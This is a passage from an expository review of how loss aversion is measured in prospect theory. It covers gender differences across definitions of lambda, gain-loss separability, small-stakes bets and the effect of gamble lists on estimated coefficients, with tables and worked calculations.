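| Markowitz | Both weights are 0.5 | v(20)/v(ℓ), with v estimated again | Less loss averse |
| Gain-loss ratio | Both weights are 0.5 and utility is linear | 20/ℓ | More loss averse |

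Bouchouicha and colleagues used exponential utility, so that λ would not depend on the unit of money.

*Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) lists the result in a literature table as greater loss aversion among men "in most cases", but only two of the four definitions show this. Counting definitions is also a poor way to settle the question. The 1979 and Markowitz versions make nearly the same calculation from the same answers, so their agreement adds little evidence.

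### How the gap reverses

The average estimates for men and women show where the gender difference changes sign. The figures below use the Markowitz version, and the ratios are calculated from the average acceptable losses.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable loss | €11.36 | €10.75 |
| Gain-loss ratio | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| Utility of gaining €20 | 16.18 | 14.77 |
| Disutility of the largest acceptable loss | 11.55 | 11.17 |
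| λ | 1.40 | 1.32 |

Women would risk 61 cents less than men to win €20, so their gain-loss ratio is higher. But women were also more cautious in choices that involved no losses. The Markowitz version attributes that caution to curvature, which reduces the value of €20 by 26% for women and 19% for men. Because the low value women place on the gain already accounts for much of their reluctance, a smaller λ is enough to account for the rest.

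The disutilities in the table are slightly larger than the losses in euros. Marginal disutility therefore rises with the size of the loss in this version, contrary to diminishing sensitivity. The effect is small for both sexes, and most of the reversal comes from the curve for gains.

In the 1992 version, caution about gains can show up as a low decision weight instead. Bouchouicha and colleagues report that the weight absorbed much of the gender difference in the gain tasks, which weakened the effect on λ. It is not obvious why this would weaken the effect, since a lower π+ also reduces λ.

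A calculation from the exponential curves behind the table makes the reason clearer. The curves imply that an even chance of €20 or nothing is worth about €8.91 for sure to men and €8.43 to women, and that an even chance of losing €20 or nothing is as bad as a sure loss of €10.15 for men and €10.35 for women. If utility is linear instead, these sure amounts imply weights of 0.446 for gains and 0.507 for losses for men, and 0.421 and 0.518 for women. The formula then gives a λ of about 1.55 for men and 1.51 for women, a much smaller gap.

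Curvature and probability weighting fit the same sure amounts but reduce the value of the €20 by different proportions. To lower the sure equivalent from €10 to €8.91, curvature must reduce the utility of €20 by 19%. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.446 has the same effect on the sure equivalent with a reduction of only 11%. So the less of women's caution the model attributes to curvature, the less it lowers their λ.

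This also means that the contradiction depends on a gender difference in choices among gains. *Risk Preferences, Gender Effects and Bayesian Econometrics* (Alam, Georgalos and Rolls, 2022) describes a review by Antonio Filippin and Paolo Crosetto of 54 replications of a standard lottery task, with about 7,000 participants. Fewer than 10% of those studies found a gender difference, and the difference in the pooled data was statistically significant but negligible. If men and women in a sample valued gains the same way and losses the same way when each came alone, all four formulas would rank them in the same order.

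### A better estimator or a different curve

Bouchouicha and colleagues estimated average parameters for the pooled sample and let them vary with gender and country. Averaging can hide differences between individuals. Alam and colleagues give an extreme example of 50 men who are risk neutral, 25 women who are risk seeking and 25 who are risk averse to the same degree. In a pooled model, women are neutral on average and gender has no effect, although no woman in the sample is neutral.

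Their remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates individual and group parameters together. In their simulations, pooled and hierarchical methods both recovered the average parameters, but the hierarchical Bayesian method was better at detecting real differences between groups. This made it reasonable to suspect that pooling had caused the 2019 contradiction.

Georgalos (2024), in *Gender effects for loss aversion*, tested this suspicion and found that hierarchical Bayesian estimation did not remove the contradiction. The algebra suggests that this is because a better estimator can give more accurate values for the weights and the curvature but cannot determine which of them belong in the formula for λ.

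When Georgalos changed the utility function, the contradiction did disappear, and women were more loss averse than men under every definition. Bouchouicha and colleagues had reported that their own results were stable under other functional forms, so the two papers differ on how much the form matters.

The average answers alone show that it can matter a great deal. The table below uses the same acceptable losses and sure amounts as the previous calculation and changes only the model used to explain them. The power functions have separate exponents for gains and losses.

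| Model | λ for men | λ for women |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility, weights of 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.32 |
| Linear utility, separate weights | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Power utility, weights of 0.5, amounts in euros | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Power utility, weights of 0.5, amounts in units of €20 | 1.78 | 1.92 |

Power utility can thus produce either gender difference, depending on the unit of money. These illustrations use averages and do not reconstruct Georgalos's estimates, but they are a reason for caution about the uniform result. Making the definitions agree does not make a function more likely to be right. The case for a function has to come from how well it predicts people's choices.

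Bouchouicha and colleagues describe the contradiction as measurement error. If the model is wrong about how people decide, the error in λ can be correlated with gender and will then appear in a regression as a gender effect. They suggest collecting enough data to find the definition and functional form that best fit each person. This would help to choose between curves and weights that make different predictions, but two people can accept the same fitted model and still disagree about how to define loss aversion.

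### Whether decision weights belong in loss aversion

Schmidt and Zank define loss aversion through choices rather than through one part of the model. A person is loss averse if, given any two bets that each offer an even chance of winning or losing a fixed stake, they prefer the one with the smaller stake. Schmidt and Zank compare this to risk aversion, which economists define as preferring the average payoff of every gamble to the gamble itself. Under expected utility theory, that preference is equivalent to concave utility, but under a theory with decision weights, a person can have it and still have convex utility. Economists therefore kept the definition in terms of choices, and Schmidt and Zank want the same for loss aversion.

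The data from the 30 countries cannot test their definition, because every mixed bet offered the same gain of €20. Under the 1992 theory, a low enough weight on losses can make a person welcome larger bets even if utility is steeper for losses than for gains.

Zank goes further and argues that the weights are part of loss aversion. The 1992 theory has two weighting functions only because people may treat the probability of a loss differently from the same probability of a gain. Zank reasons that if the sign of the outcome is the sole cause of that difference, the difference is part of people's attitude to losses. Comparing the weighting functions also isolates the effect of sign better than comparing utilities, because both functions apply to the same probabilities. Gains and losses are different outcomes, so a difference between their utilities might come from basic utility.

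Zank's index for a bet with a probability p of winning x and the same probability of losing x is a product:

(−U(−x)/U(x)) · (w−(p)/w+(p)).

A person dislikes the bet if the product is above 1. Zank's index restores the influence of the weights, which the 2019 formula removes from λ using π+/π−. Removing it leaves the multiplier on utility that Köbberling and Wakker define.

With linear utility, the gender comparison depends on which of these two views one takes. Zank's index at even odds is λ · π−/π+, and substituting the formula for λ gives 20/ℓ, the plain gain-loss ratio. In the linear example above, the utility-only measure is 1.55 for men and 1.51 for women, whereas Zank's index is 1.76 for men and 1.86 for women. Both calculations use the same weights, curve and answers, but women are more loss averse than men if the weights count as loss aversion and marginally less so if they do not.

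How much the weights add in general is uncertain. Zank suggests a factor of about 1.29, from parameters that Abdellaoui had estimated in 2000 for the weighting function

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

The height parameter δ was 0.84 for losses and 0.65 for gains, a ratio of 1.29. The loss weight is 1.29 times the gain weight only at very small probabilities, and only if γ is the same for gains and losses. At even odds the weight is δ/(1 + δ), which is 0.457 for losses and 0.394 for gains, so the factor is 1.16. The 1992 weighting functions give a factor of 1.08 at even odds, but it approaches zero as the probability does because their curvature parameters differ for gains and losses. With a λ of 2.25 and equal exponents, Zank's index would then fall below 1 only for probabilities smaller than about one in 25,000, so this is more of a problem for the theory than for experiments.

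Schmidt and Zank's stronger definition is hard to satisfy at ordinary probabilities. It requires people to dislike any equal increase in a gain and a loss of the same size and probability, whatever else the lottery contains. Suppose a lottery has a 1% chance of its top prize, $100, a 1% chance of losing $100 and a 40% chance of losing much more. With the 1992 median weighting functions, the prize has a decision weight of about 0.055 and the $100 loss has one of about 0.006. A person would therefore welcome raising both amounts to $110 unless the extra $10 of loss mattered almost nine times as much as the extra $10 of gain.

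Schmidt and Zank conclude that a weighting function for gains cannot be too steep if people are loss averse in this sense. One could as easily conclude that the definition is too strict. Someone who overweights a small chance of the top prize may still hate losing, and calling that person insufficiently loss averse confuses overweighting with a lack of loss aversion.

This is also the main difficulty with including the weights. Zank shows that they can depend on whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, but that dependence need not be an aversion to losing, since people might judge the probabilities of losses differently. Zank admits that there were too few studies of weighting for losses to verify the measure, and calls the heavier weighting of loss probabilities a hypothesis.

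### Adding the gain part to the loss part

All three model-based definitions in the 2019 study assume gain-loss separability, which lets researchers apply the weights and curves from gain-only and loss-only choices to the mixed bet. Wu and Markle (2008), in *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory*, tested this assumption through a condition called double matching, which requires two mixed prospects to be equally good if their gain parts are equally good and their loss parts are equally good.

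One of their tests used these prospects:

- H, an even chance of winning $4,200 or losing $3,000
- L, a 75% chance of winning $3,000 and a 25% chance of losing $4,500

L pays $1,125 on average and H only $600. Yet 52% of participants chose H, according to *when gamblers make wrong call* (2010), a summary from HKUST, the university where Markle then worked. When participants saw the gain and loss parts separately, they preferred L's by a wide margin in both cases.

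No set of weights and utilities can reconcile these preferences in one person. Preferring the gain part of L means that

w+(0.75)U(3,000) > w+(0.5)U(4,200),

and preferring its loss part means that

w−(0.25)U(−4,500) > w−(0.5)U(−3,000).

Adding the two inequalities implies that L is better than H. Loss aversion cannot solve this problem for the theory, because λ multiplies both sides of the second inequality and cancels.

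A 52% share is close to an even split and would prove little by itself, but the same reversal appeared in 28 of 34 tests, with several hundred participants in total. Wu and Markle attribute it to people paying less attention to differences in probability when a gamble mixes gains and losses. Someone who ignored the probabilities would choose H, since its gain is larger than L's and its loss is smaller. HKUST reports two possible reasons for the inattention, which the choices do not distinguish between. Losses may arouse emotions that also affect how people judge the gains and discourage calculation, or people may find gains and losses hard to compare because the brain processes them in different places.

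If Wu and Markle are right, one could repair prospect theory by giving mixed prospects their own, flatter weighting functions. *Gain–loss separability and coalescing in risky decision making* tested this repair along with the 1979 and 1992 versions. Coalescing means that dividing an outcome into two branches makes no difference, so two 10% chances of winning $50 are as good as one 20% chance. The repaired theory allows violations of separability but not of coalescing. The experiment found systematic violations of both, as the rival transfer of attention exchange model predicted. In that model, the weight of an outcome depends on how attention moves between the branches of a gamble. New weights for mixed prospects would therefore not be enough to repair prospect theory.

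In *Risk Behavior for Gain, Loss and Mixed Prospects*, Brooks, Peters and Zank (2011) found some support for prospect theory, with evidence that decision weights influence choices at the aggregate level. But their data also confirmed that it is worth treating behaviour towards gain, loss and mixed prospects as three categories. This fits Por and Budescu's (2012) warning in *Revisiting the Gain-Loss Separability Assumption in Prospect Theory* that violations of separability may limit how far results from gains or losses alone apply to mixed prospects.

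The 2019 estimates may be less affected than these results suggest, because all the bets had even odds, and inattention to differences in probability matters most when probabilities differ. But the gender gap is so small that a slight failure of separability could remove it. In the Markowitz version, men's λ is about 6% higher than women's. The gap would vanish if the ratio of the gain weight to the loss weight in a mixed bet were 6% higher for women than for men, and choices among gains or losses alone would not reveal this difference in ratios.

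The gain-loss ratio avoids this problem because it requires no model of how people combine gains with losses. Bouchouicha and colleagues accept it as evidence that women were more reluctant than men to take the mixed bet, but not as a measure of loss aversion, because someone who simply values €20 less will also demand better terms.

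## Whether loss aversion disappears for small stakes

The simplest test of loss aversion is to offer people an even chance of winning or losing the same sum and count how many refuse. Kahneman and Tversky expected most people to refuse. In *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, Ert and Erev (2013) found that 78% of students refused when the sum was 100 shekels, worth about $27, but only 52% refused when it was 10. They concluded that people do not generally give losses more weight than gains, and that certain features of experiments make them behave as if they did.

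### The 10-shekel bet

In this experiment, 46 students made four choices among some unrelated ones, and a random draw decided which choice counted for real money.

| Safe option | Risky option, at even odds | Took the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Win or lose 100 | 22% |
| 0 | Win or lose 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 200 or 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 20 or 0 | 43% |

The last two rows add 100 or 10 shekels to every outcome of the first two choices, which removes the losses. Students were still about as cautious as before. This strengthens the challenge, because a general dislike of large risks could explain all four rows without any loss aversion.

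The students knew that any loss would come out of their fee for attending, but they didn't know how large the fee would be. They could reasonably expect it to cover a loss of 10 shekels but not one of 100, so some may not have seen the small bet as involving a real loss. Ert and Erev tested this explanation with 72 students who had earned 20 to 32 shekels in an unrelated experiment and could lose some of that money. The students chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20, and 58% chose the bet for 20.

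Errors could also reduce refusals at small stakes without any change in λ. Suppose utility is linear and people make more errors when options are close in value, as in the model Harrison and Swarthout used. The 10-shekel bet is then a tenth as unattractive as the 100-shekel bet. If errors reduced refusals of the larger bet to 78%, the model would predict that 53% of people refuse the smaller one, almost exactly the observed share.

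But another of Ert and Erev's experiments suggests that students were not that careless with small sums. Of 22 students, 20 preferred an even chance of winning 6 or losing 5 shekels to an even chance of winning or losing 4. When the larger loss was 7 instead of 5, only one preferred the first bet. With linear utility and equal decision weights, a person with a λ of 2 would be indifferent in the first choice, so nearly all the students behaved as if their λ was below 2. Ten of the 22 also chose an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels over an even chance of winning or losing 1.

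### Other influences on caution

Ert and Erev found that changing several things besides the size of the stake could make students look more or less loss averse. The percentages below are the shares of students who chose the riskier option.

| Comparison | More cautious version | Less cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| An offer to play a bet of 1,000 agorot, or a choice between that bet and 0 | 32% | 49% |
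| 5 shekels for sure or an even chance of winning 15 or losing 5, with amounts in agorot or in shekels | 38% | 51% |
| A bet listed mostly with better ones, or in the middle of a balanced list | 34% | 62% |
| 90 choices at uneven odds, with average payoffs always similar or often clearly different | 41% | 50% |

There are 100 agorot in a shekel, so the bet in the first row is the 10-shekel bet in smaller units. When Ert and Erev stated it in shekels, 53% agreed to play and 52% chose it over zero. The offer to play therefore made people cautious only when the numbers were large. Under prospect theory with power utility, changing the unit should make no difference, so no value of λ can explain why 53% accepted the bet in shekels but only 32% accepted it in agorot.

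Ert and Erev suggest that large numbers lead people to simplify a choice by looking at the chance of a gain. In the second row, the safe option guarantees a gain, so this rule favours it. When they added 35 shekels to every outcome, both options guaranteed a gain. In that version, 54% took the risk when the amounts were in agorot, compared with 31% when they were in shekels.

Students who made 90 choices between bets with similar average payoffs started out roughly neutral and became more cautious, although they never learned the outcomes. Ert and Erev speculate that people drift towards easy rules, such as avoiding the worst outcome, when following them barely lowers their average payoff. When the bets' average payoffs often differed clearly, the same rule would have lowered the students' average payoff more, and they remained neutral overall.

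Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, also found an effect of the stake itself, in a much larger sample. They asked 400 people online about imaginary bets with equal gains and losses, and 64% accepted at $10, 50% at $20 and 35% at $40. In a separate group of 400, 34% accepted at $100.

Ert and Erev also point out that published values of λ tend to be higher in studies with larger amounts. The lowest values, about 0.8 to 1.0, come from a study with stakes of up to $8. The highest, 2.61, comes from the 2008 experiment by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, which used amounts of up to €10,000. This comparison is weaker evidence than the bets, because the studies did not all calculate λ in the same way.

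### Why a loss-averse person might accept

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon reply that under the 1992 version of prospect theory, accepting a symmetric bet does not rule out loss aversion. In their example, a person with linear utility and decision weights of 0.5 for the gain and 0.4 for the loss has a λ of 1.25 but is indifferent to the bet.

This explains indifference to the 10-shekel bet but not the effect of the stake. With linear utility, the same person would also be indifferent to the 100-shekel bet. Explaining both results with a constant λ also requires utility for gains to flatten faster than utility for losses.

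The exponential formula makes this possible. Suppose the weights are the same, λ is 1.25, α is 0.004 per shekel for gains, and β is 0.002 per shekel for losses. At 100 shekels, the weighted gain is worth 41.2 and the weighted loss 45.3, so the person refuses. At 10 shekels, the values are 4.90 and 4.95, so even a small error could lead the person to accept. The person looks loss averse at 100 shekels and almost neutral at 10, although the slope ratio at zero is 1.25 in both cases.

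Bleichrodt and L'Haridon also respond to the comparison with gambles that have no losses. In their own experiment, 80% of students refused an even chance of winning or losing €2,000, and 78% preferred €1,000 for sure to an even chance of €2,000 or nothing. They note that Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters predict both majorities. However, under these parameters the first bet is worse than its safe alternative by about 483 units of utility, and the second by only about 99. If people make errors, they should refuse the first bet noticeably more often than the second, but these students refused both at about the same rate.

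### One sequence from losses to gains

Separating loss aversion from decision weights and curvature requires more than one bet. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring loss aversion under ambiguity*, extended the trade-off method to a single standard sequence that runs from losses through zero to gains. Their method works equally well under ambiguity, where people do not know the probabilities, and with known odds.

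Three questions connect the two sides, much as in the 2007 experiment in Cachan. In an invented example, a person gives these answers, where w+ and w− are the weights of an even chance:

- An even chance of winning 2,000 or losing 1,200 is as good as no bet, so w+ · U(2,000) = −w− · U(−1,200).
- An even chance of winning 2,000 or nothing is as good as 720 for sure, so U(720) = w+ · U(2,000).
- An even chance of losing 1,200 or nothing is as bad as losing 540 for sure, so U(−540) = w− · U(−1,200).

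Together these give U(720) = −U(−540). As in Cachan, the ratio of the average slope for losses to the average slope for gains is therefore the gain divided by the loss, or 720/540 = 1.33. This ratio equals Köbberling and Wakker's index if utility is linear between zero and each of the two amounts, and otherwise only approximates it.

The person in the example wanted a possible gain 1.67 times the possible loss. If utility is linear, the answers imply weights of 0.36 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, which account for the difference between 1.67 and 1.33.

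The experimenter can then extend the sequence on each side with trade-off questions. For gains, the experimenter first finds a loss M such that an even chance of winning 720 or losing M is as good as an even chance of nothing or losing 300. The experimenter then finds a larger gain X such that an even chance of winning X or losing M is as good as an even chance of winning 720 or losing 300. As in the original method, the weights and the two losses are the same in both questions and cancel, so the step from 720 to X adds as much utility as the step from 0 to 720. The procedure for losses is the mirror image. The steps for gains and losses are all equal in utility because the first gain and the first loss have the same absolute utility.

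Every stage uses mixed prospects, so the method depends on gain-loss separability. In their 2013 working paper, Abdellaoui and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss of 300 with zero and measuring the second and third gains again. The theory predicts that the gains will stay the same. The differences were not significant, although the difference in the second gain was close to significant when students knew the odds (p = 0.055).

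### The same questions at €10 and €2,000

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon applied the method to 266 students in Rotterdam. One group of 144 started from a gain of €2,000. The other 122 started from €10 and answered the same questions with every amount divided by 200. Each student answered once for an urn with five red and five black balls, which gives even odds, and once for an urn with an unknown mix. The gains and losses were all imaginary, and everyone received €10 for taking part. The researchers lost one student's data in a computer crash and excluded 23 who had preferred less money to more in important early questions. The results for the remaining 242 were:

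| | Known odds, small stakes | Known odds, high stakes | Unknown odds, small stakes | Unknown odds, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median slope ratio at zero | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| Median ratio of totals at equal amounts | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
| Loss averse by slope ratio | 65% | 60% | 72% | 63% |
| Median exponent for losses | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Median exponent for gains | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

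The loss aversion coefficients were significantly above 1 in every condition, including those with small stakes, but well below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon think a value around or slightly below 1.5 is more plausible.

The evidence on whether the size of the stake itself affects loss aversion is mixed. With known odds, a gain had to be 1.41 times as large as a loss to match it at small stakes and 1.68 times at high stakes, based on lines fitted to the median gains and losses in each sequence. The difference was statistically significant. But each line summarises only five pairs of medians, and every answer in a sequence affects the next, so the test may overstate the certainty of the difference.

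Individual students' coefficients did not differ significantly between small and high stakes, but they varied so widely that a moderate effect is still possible. For slope ratios with known odds, a rough calculation from the published quartiles suggests that the true median at high stakes could be anywhere from 0.2 lower to 0.4 higher than at small stakes. The share of loss-averse students was slightly larger at small stakes, the opposite of what Ert and Erev's results would suggest.

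Other differences between samples may matter more than the stake. In the 2013 working paper, 72 students at the same school answered questions with the same €2,000 starting gain, and their median slope ratio with known odds was 1.86, compared with 1.35 here. That gap is larger than any difference between small and high stakes in the 2023 experiment, though the answers varied so much that it could be due to chance.

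Utility for losses was convex on average at both small and high stakes. At the median exponents, losing a second €100 adds 15% to 23% less disutility than losing the first. With known odds, 64% of students had convex utility for losses at small stakes and 61% at high stakes. These shares are larger than those in the earlier trade-off studies, partly because the researchers counted almost any departure from a straight line as curvature.

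The similar curvature with amounts 200 times smaller is surprising. If utility curves because of what money can buy, it should be almost linear over a few euros. Similar exponents at both stakes fit better with the idea that people perceive differences between large numbers less sharply, whatever the numbers represent. Curvature could still change when losses become ruinous, since €2,000 is far from ruinous for most people.

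The exponents for gains and losses were also similar, which makes it unlikely that the explanation is a constant λ combined with utility that flattens faster for gains than for losses. That combination could still describe some individuals, but the typical Rotterdam student's ratio of disutility to utility would have been much the same at every stake.

### More refusals than loss aversion

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's example describes someone who accepts or nearly accepts a symmetric bet despite being loss averse. In their data, the reverse was more common, with students refusing the bet without being loss averse. With known odds, 76% of students refused an even chance of winning or losing €10, but only 65% were loss averse by the slope ratio. At €2,000, the shares were 80% and 60%. At least a tenth of students at €10 and a fifth at €2,000 must therefore have refused the bet without being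 loss averse by this measure. Decision weights, curvature or errors made these students appear loss averse.

The 76% also means that the experiment did not reproduce the result it was meant to explain. Ert and Erev's students were divided over a 10-shekel bet, and measuring λ in a group that mostly refuses small bets cannot show whether people like those students still have a λ above 1. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon acknowledge that their small stakes may have been too large, because 10 shekels were worth only about €2.50, and suggest that loss aversion might disappear somewhere between €2.50 and €10.

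But the size of the bet probably isn't the whole explanation, since most of Zeif and Yechiam's participants accepted a bet of $10. The Rotterdam procedure may also have contributed. The symmetric bet was the first in a series adjusted to find an acceptable loss, so a student who refused it saw a better offer next. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon note that such repeated choices without feedback resemble the long experiments in which Ert and Erev found more caution.

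Imaginary money may also have increased the number of refusals. Zeif and Yechiam found that 52% of people accepted an imaginary bet of $6, compared with 68.5% in a similar task with real money. However, the second group had just received $8 to cover their losses and may have cared less about losing it. Chapman and Snowberg (2025), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, used paid choices in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total. Around half would accept gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, so student samples may overstate how common it is in the population. The use of students cannot explain why the Rotterdam results disagree with Ert and Erev's, because both came from students.

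### A coefficient or a choice

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ert and Erev want to know when people avoid risks that involve losses, while Bleichrodt and L'Haridon want to know how steep utility is on either side of zero. The share of people who accept similar bets is a more direct measure than the steepness of utility for predicting whether people will take a small bet.

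Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, build a measure that is closer to people's choices, using the probabilities at which a person accepts one option over another. It covers aversion to both symmetric and lopsided bets. They show that it can disagree with measures based on curvature when people weight probabilities. This kind of measure includes the effect of the probability weights that Bleichrodt and L'Haridon remove.

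Separating λ from the weights is useful if it helps to predict something that refusals of bets do not. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon report that students' loss aversion coefficients with known and unknown odds correlated at 0.38 to 0.44, and see this as a sign of a fairly stable trait. But each student answered both sets of questions in one session and by the same method, so the correlation could also come from habits in how students answer. A harder test would be whether λ measured this way predicts how the same people trade goods, where no probabilities are involved. Zeif and Yechiam tried something similar with a simpler λ that assumes linear utility and equal weights. It had a correlation of only 0.16 with the gap between people's selling and buying prices for a lottery ticket.

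## How the choice of gambles changes the measured coefficient

Ert and Erev found that more people took a bet when it was in the middle of a balanced list than when most of the other bets were better. An experimenter may therefore influence λ just by choosing which bets to offer. The popular accept-or-reject task is open to this problem because its λ comes entirely from answers to one list.

### Estimating λ from yes-or-no answers

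In this task, people see a series of even chances of winning G or losing L, and accept or refuse each one. The researcher then fits a logistic regression to each person's answers:

log(P/(1 − P)) = b + β_G · G − β_L · L,

where P is the probability of accepting. β_G is the effect of an extra dollar of gain, β_L is the effect of an extra dollar of loss, and λ is β_L/β_G. The constant b captures a general readiness to accept bets, whatever the amounts. The method assumes linear utility and equal decision weights.

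In 2007, Tom and colleagues used the task in a brain-imaging experiment with gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, and found a median λ of 1.93. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020) point out in *Losing my loss aversion* that Tom and colleagues chose those ranges because earlier studies had suggested that people are about twice as sensitive to losses as to gains. Other researchers have kept the two-to-one ratio. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, for example, pairs gains of 200 to 640 Taiwanese dollars with losses of 100 to 320.

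Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, tested whether such lists help to produce the familiar result. In one of their lists, gains run from $12 to $40 in steps of $4, losses run from $6 to $20 in steps of $2, and every gain is paired with every loss. Of the 64 bets, 55 win money on average, 3 break even and 6 lose money. Someone with a λ of 2 would accept 28, refuse 28 and be indifferent to the other 8. This list is therefore balanced around a λ of 2, whereas a list in which gains and losses both run from $6 to $20 is balanced around a λ of 1.

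A habit of accepting about half the bets would not by itself distort λ. Someone who accepts the half with the highest average payoffs still gives a dollar of gain and a dollar of loss equal weight, so the habit changes b and leaves λ at 1. Walasek and Stewart confirmed this with simulated participants. The list of gambles can change λ only by changing how much weight people give each dollar of gain or loss.

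### Judging an amount by its rank

Decision by sampling, a theory that Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown published in 2006, explains how that could happen. In this theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with others in memory and counting how many it exceeds. If the others are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 exceeds two of the five and has a value of 2/5.

The theory assumes that people compare each gain with other gains and each loss with other losses. In the list with larger gains, a gain of $20 exceeds two of the eight gains, and a loss of $10 exceeds two of the eight losses. Because the two amounts have the same rank, they cancel, and the person appears to have a λ of 2. Reversing the ranges should give a λ of 0.5, and equal ranges should give a λ of 1.

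Walasek and Stewart assigned people to lists at random. For their first two experiments, they recruited 358 and 423 people online and used imaginary bets. For the last experiment, they recruited 88 people at the University of Warwick, gave each £6, and played out one bet at a tenth of its stated amounts if the person had accepted it. The table gives the median λ after exclusions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Gains to 40, losses to 20 | Both to 20 | Both to 40 | Gains to 20, losses to 40 |
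|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 323 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Repeat | 382 | 1.59 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Laboratory | 82 | 1.81 | – | 1.23 | 0.93 |

In another online experiment, with 401 people analysed, the median loss aversion coefficient was 2.28 when gains went up to $60 and losses to $20, and 1.01 when gains went up to $20 and losses to $60.

The evidence that loss aversion disappeared is stronger than the evidence that it reversed. None of the coefficients came close to 0.5, and only the repeat experiment had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 1. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people also compare the amounts with those they remember from daily life. Bank accounts show more small debits than small credits, so a given sum ranks higher as a loss than as a gain. That would push λ above 1 even before the list has any effect.

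### The same bets in different company

André and de Langhe, in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, object that each condition's λ came from a different set of bets. When they used only the bets that appeared in every condition, λ no longer differed.

Diminishing sensitivity could make the estimated λ depend on which gambles people are offered. Suppose a person has a true λ of 1 and an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses. Because utility is flatter over larger amounts, a straight-line fit can give a λ as high as about 1.09 when the gains are twice as large as the losses, and as low as 0.92 when the losses are twice as large as the gains. This particular distortion is small, since it would take an exponent of about 0.16 to produce a λ of 1.79 this way.

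Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, concede that comparing λ across the lists was a mistake, but argue that people still accepted the shared bets at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. They also consider λ too unreliable to conclude much from the fact that it didn't change. Only nine bets appeared in all four lists of the first experiment, those with gains and losses of $12, $16 or $20, so an estimate from them is bound to be imprecise.

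Different acceptance rates need not mean different loss aversion. In the regression, the attraction of an even chance of winning or losing x is

b + β_G · (1 − λ) · x.

A change in b makes all these bets more or less attractive by the same amount, while a λ above 1 makes them less attractive as x grows. André and de Langhe found that refusals of the shared bets rose with the amounts at about the same rate in every condition. This suggests the lists changed people's general readiness to bet, and it counts against decision by sampling, which predicts different rates. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart answer that the task cannot reliably separate b from λ. André and de Langhe (2021) were not persuaded, and in *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data* they recommend, among other things, fixing a flawed experiment.

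Rakow and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by reporting how often people accepted identical bets. They gave each of 154 people a list of bets with gains of up to 80 and losses of up to 40, or the reverse. People accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same amount 30% of the time when the list had larger gains, compared with 66% when it had larger losses. The median λ was 1.36 with larger gains and 0.85 with larger losses. In a second session, after 109 people had switched to another condition, the acceptance rates were 29% and 53%.

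Some people saw the amounts in pence and others in pounds. This hundredfold difference had no significant effect on λ, although people accepted equal bets less often in pounds. Unlike in Ert and Erev's result, the other bets in the list mattered more here than the size of the stake.

### Rank, range and a weaker effect

Using larger gains in a list of gambles changes both the range of the gains and the rank of each one. In *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, Walasek and Stewart (2018) separated these effects by keeping the range fixed and changing where the amounts clustered. If most gains are small and most losses are large, £16 ranks high in size among the gains and low among the losses, so a gamble between winning £16 and losing £16 should look attractive.

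Because the researchers no longer trusted λ, they measured the share of all combinations of gain and loss that a person would probably accept. A share of 0.5 means neutrality, and a smaller share means more caution. In their first experiment, the median share was 0.43 when the ranks of the gains and losses favoured accepting and 0.35 when they did not. This difference of 0.08 was in the direction predicted by decision by sampling, but much smaller than the predicted 0.54. Two further experiments gave differences of 0.12 and 0.07.

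The theory also predicts a larger effect in people who remember the amounts better, but scores on a memory test barely correlated with willingness to bet. Showing the full set of amounts on the screen did not strengthen the effect either. When Walasek and Stewart changed the ranges as well, the difference was again only 0.08 and people were cautious with both lists. When they reanalysed their 2014 data with the new measure, they found a reversal in just one of the four experiments.

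Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt (2024), in *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts*, offer a mechanism based on range. A neuron's firing rate is limited, so a network that must represent larger gains responds less to each extra dollar. In their simulations, loss aversion appears when gains cover a wider range than losses and reverses when losses cover the wider range. They also report that, in two brain-imaging datasets, people's loss aversion gradually adapted to the gains on offer. Range alone would not predict the effects of clustering, however, so rank probably also has some effect.

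### Loss aversion in 17,720 people

Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, defended loss aversion with five samples far more varied than the usual student samples. One consisted of 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, who considered imaginary coin tosses with a gain of €6 and a loss of between €2 and €7. The other four were surveys of American households from 2010 to 2016, with 17,360 people in total. The 2010 survey used an imaginary gain of $20 with losses of $2 to $25. The later surveys used a gain of $100 with losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100.

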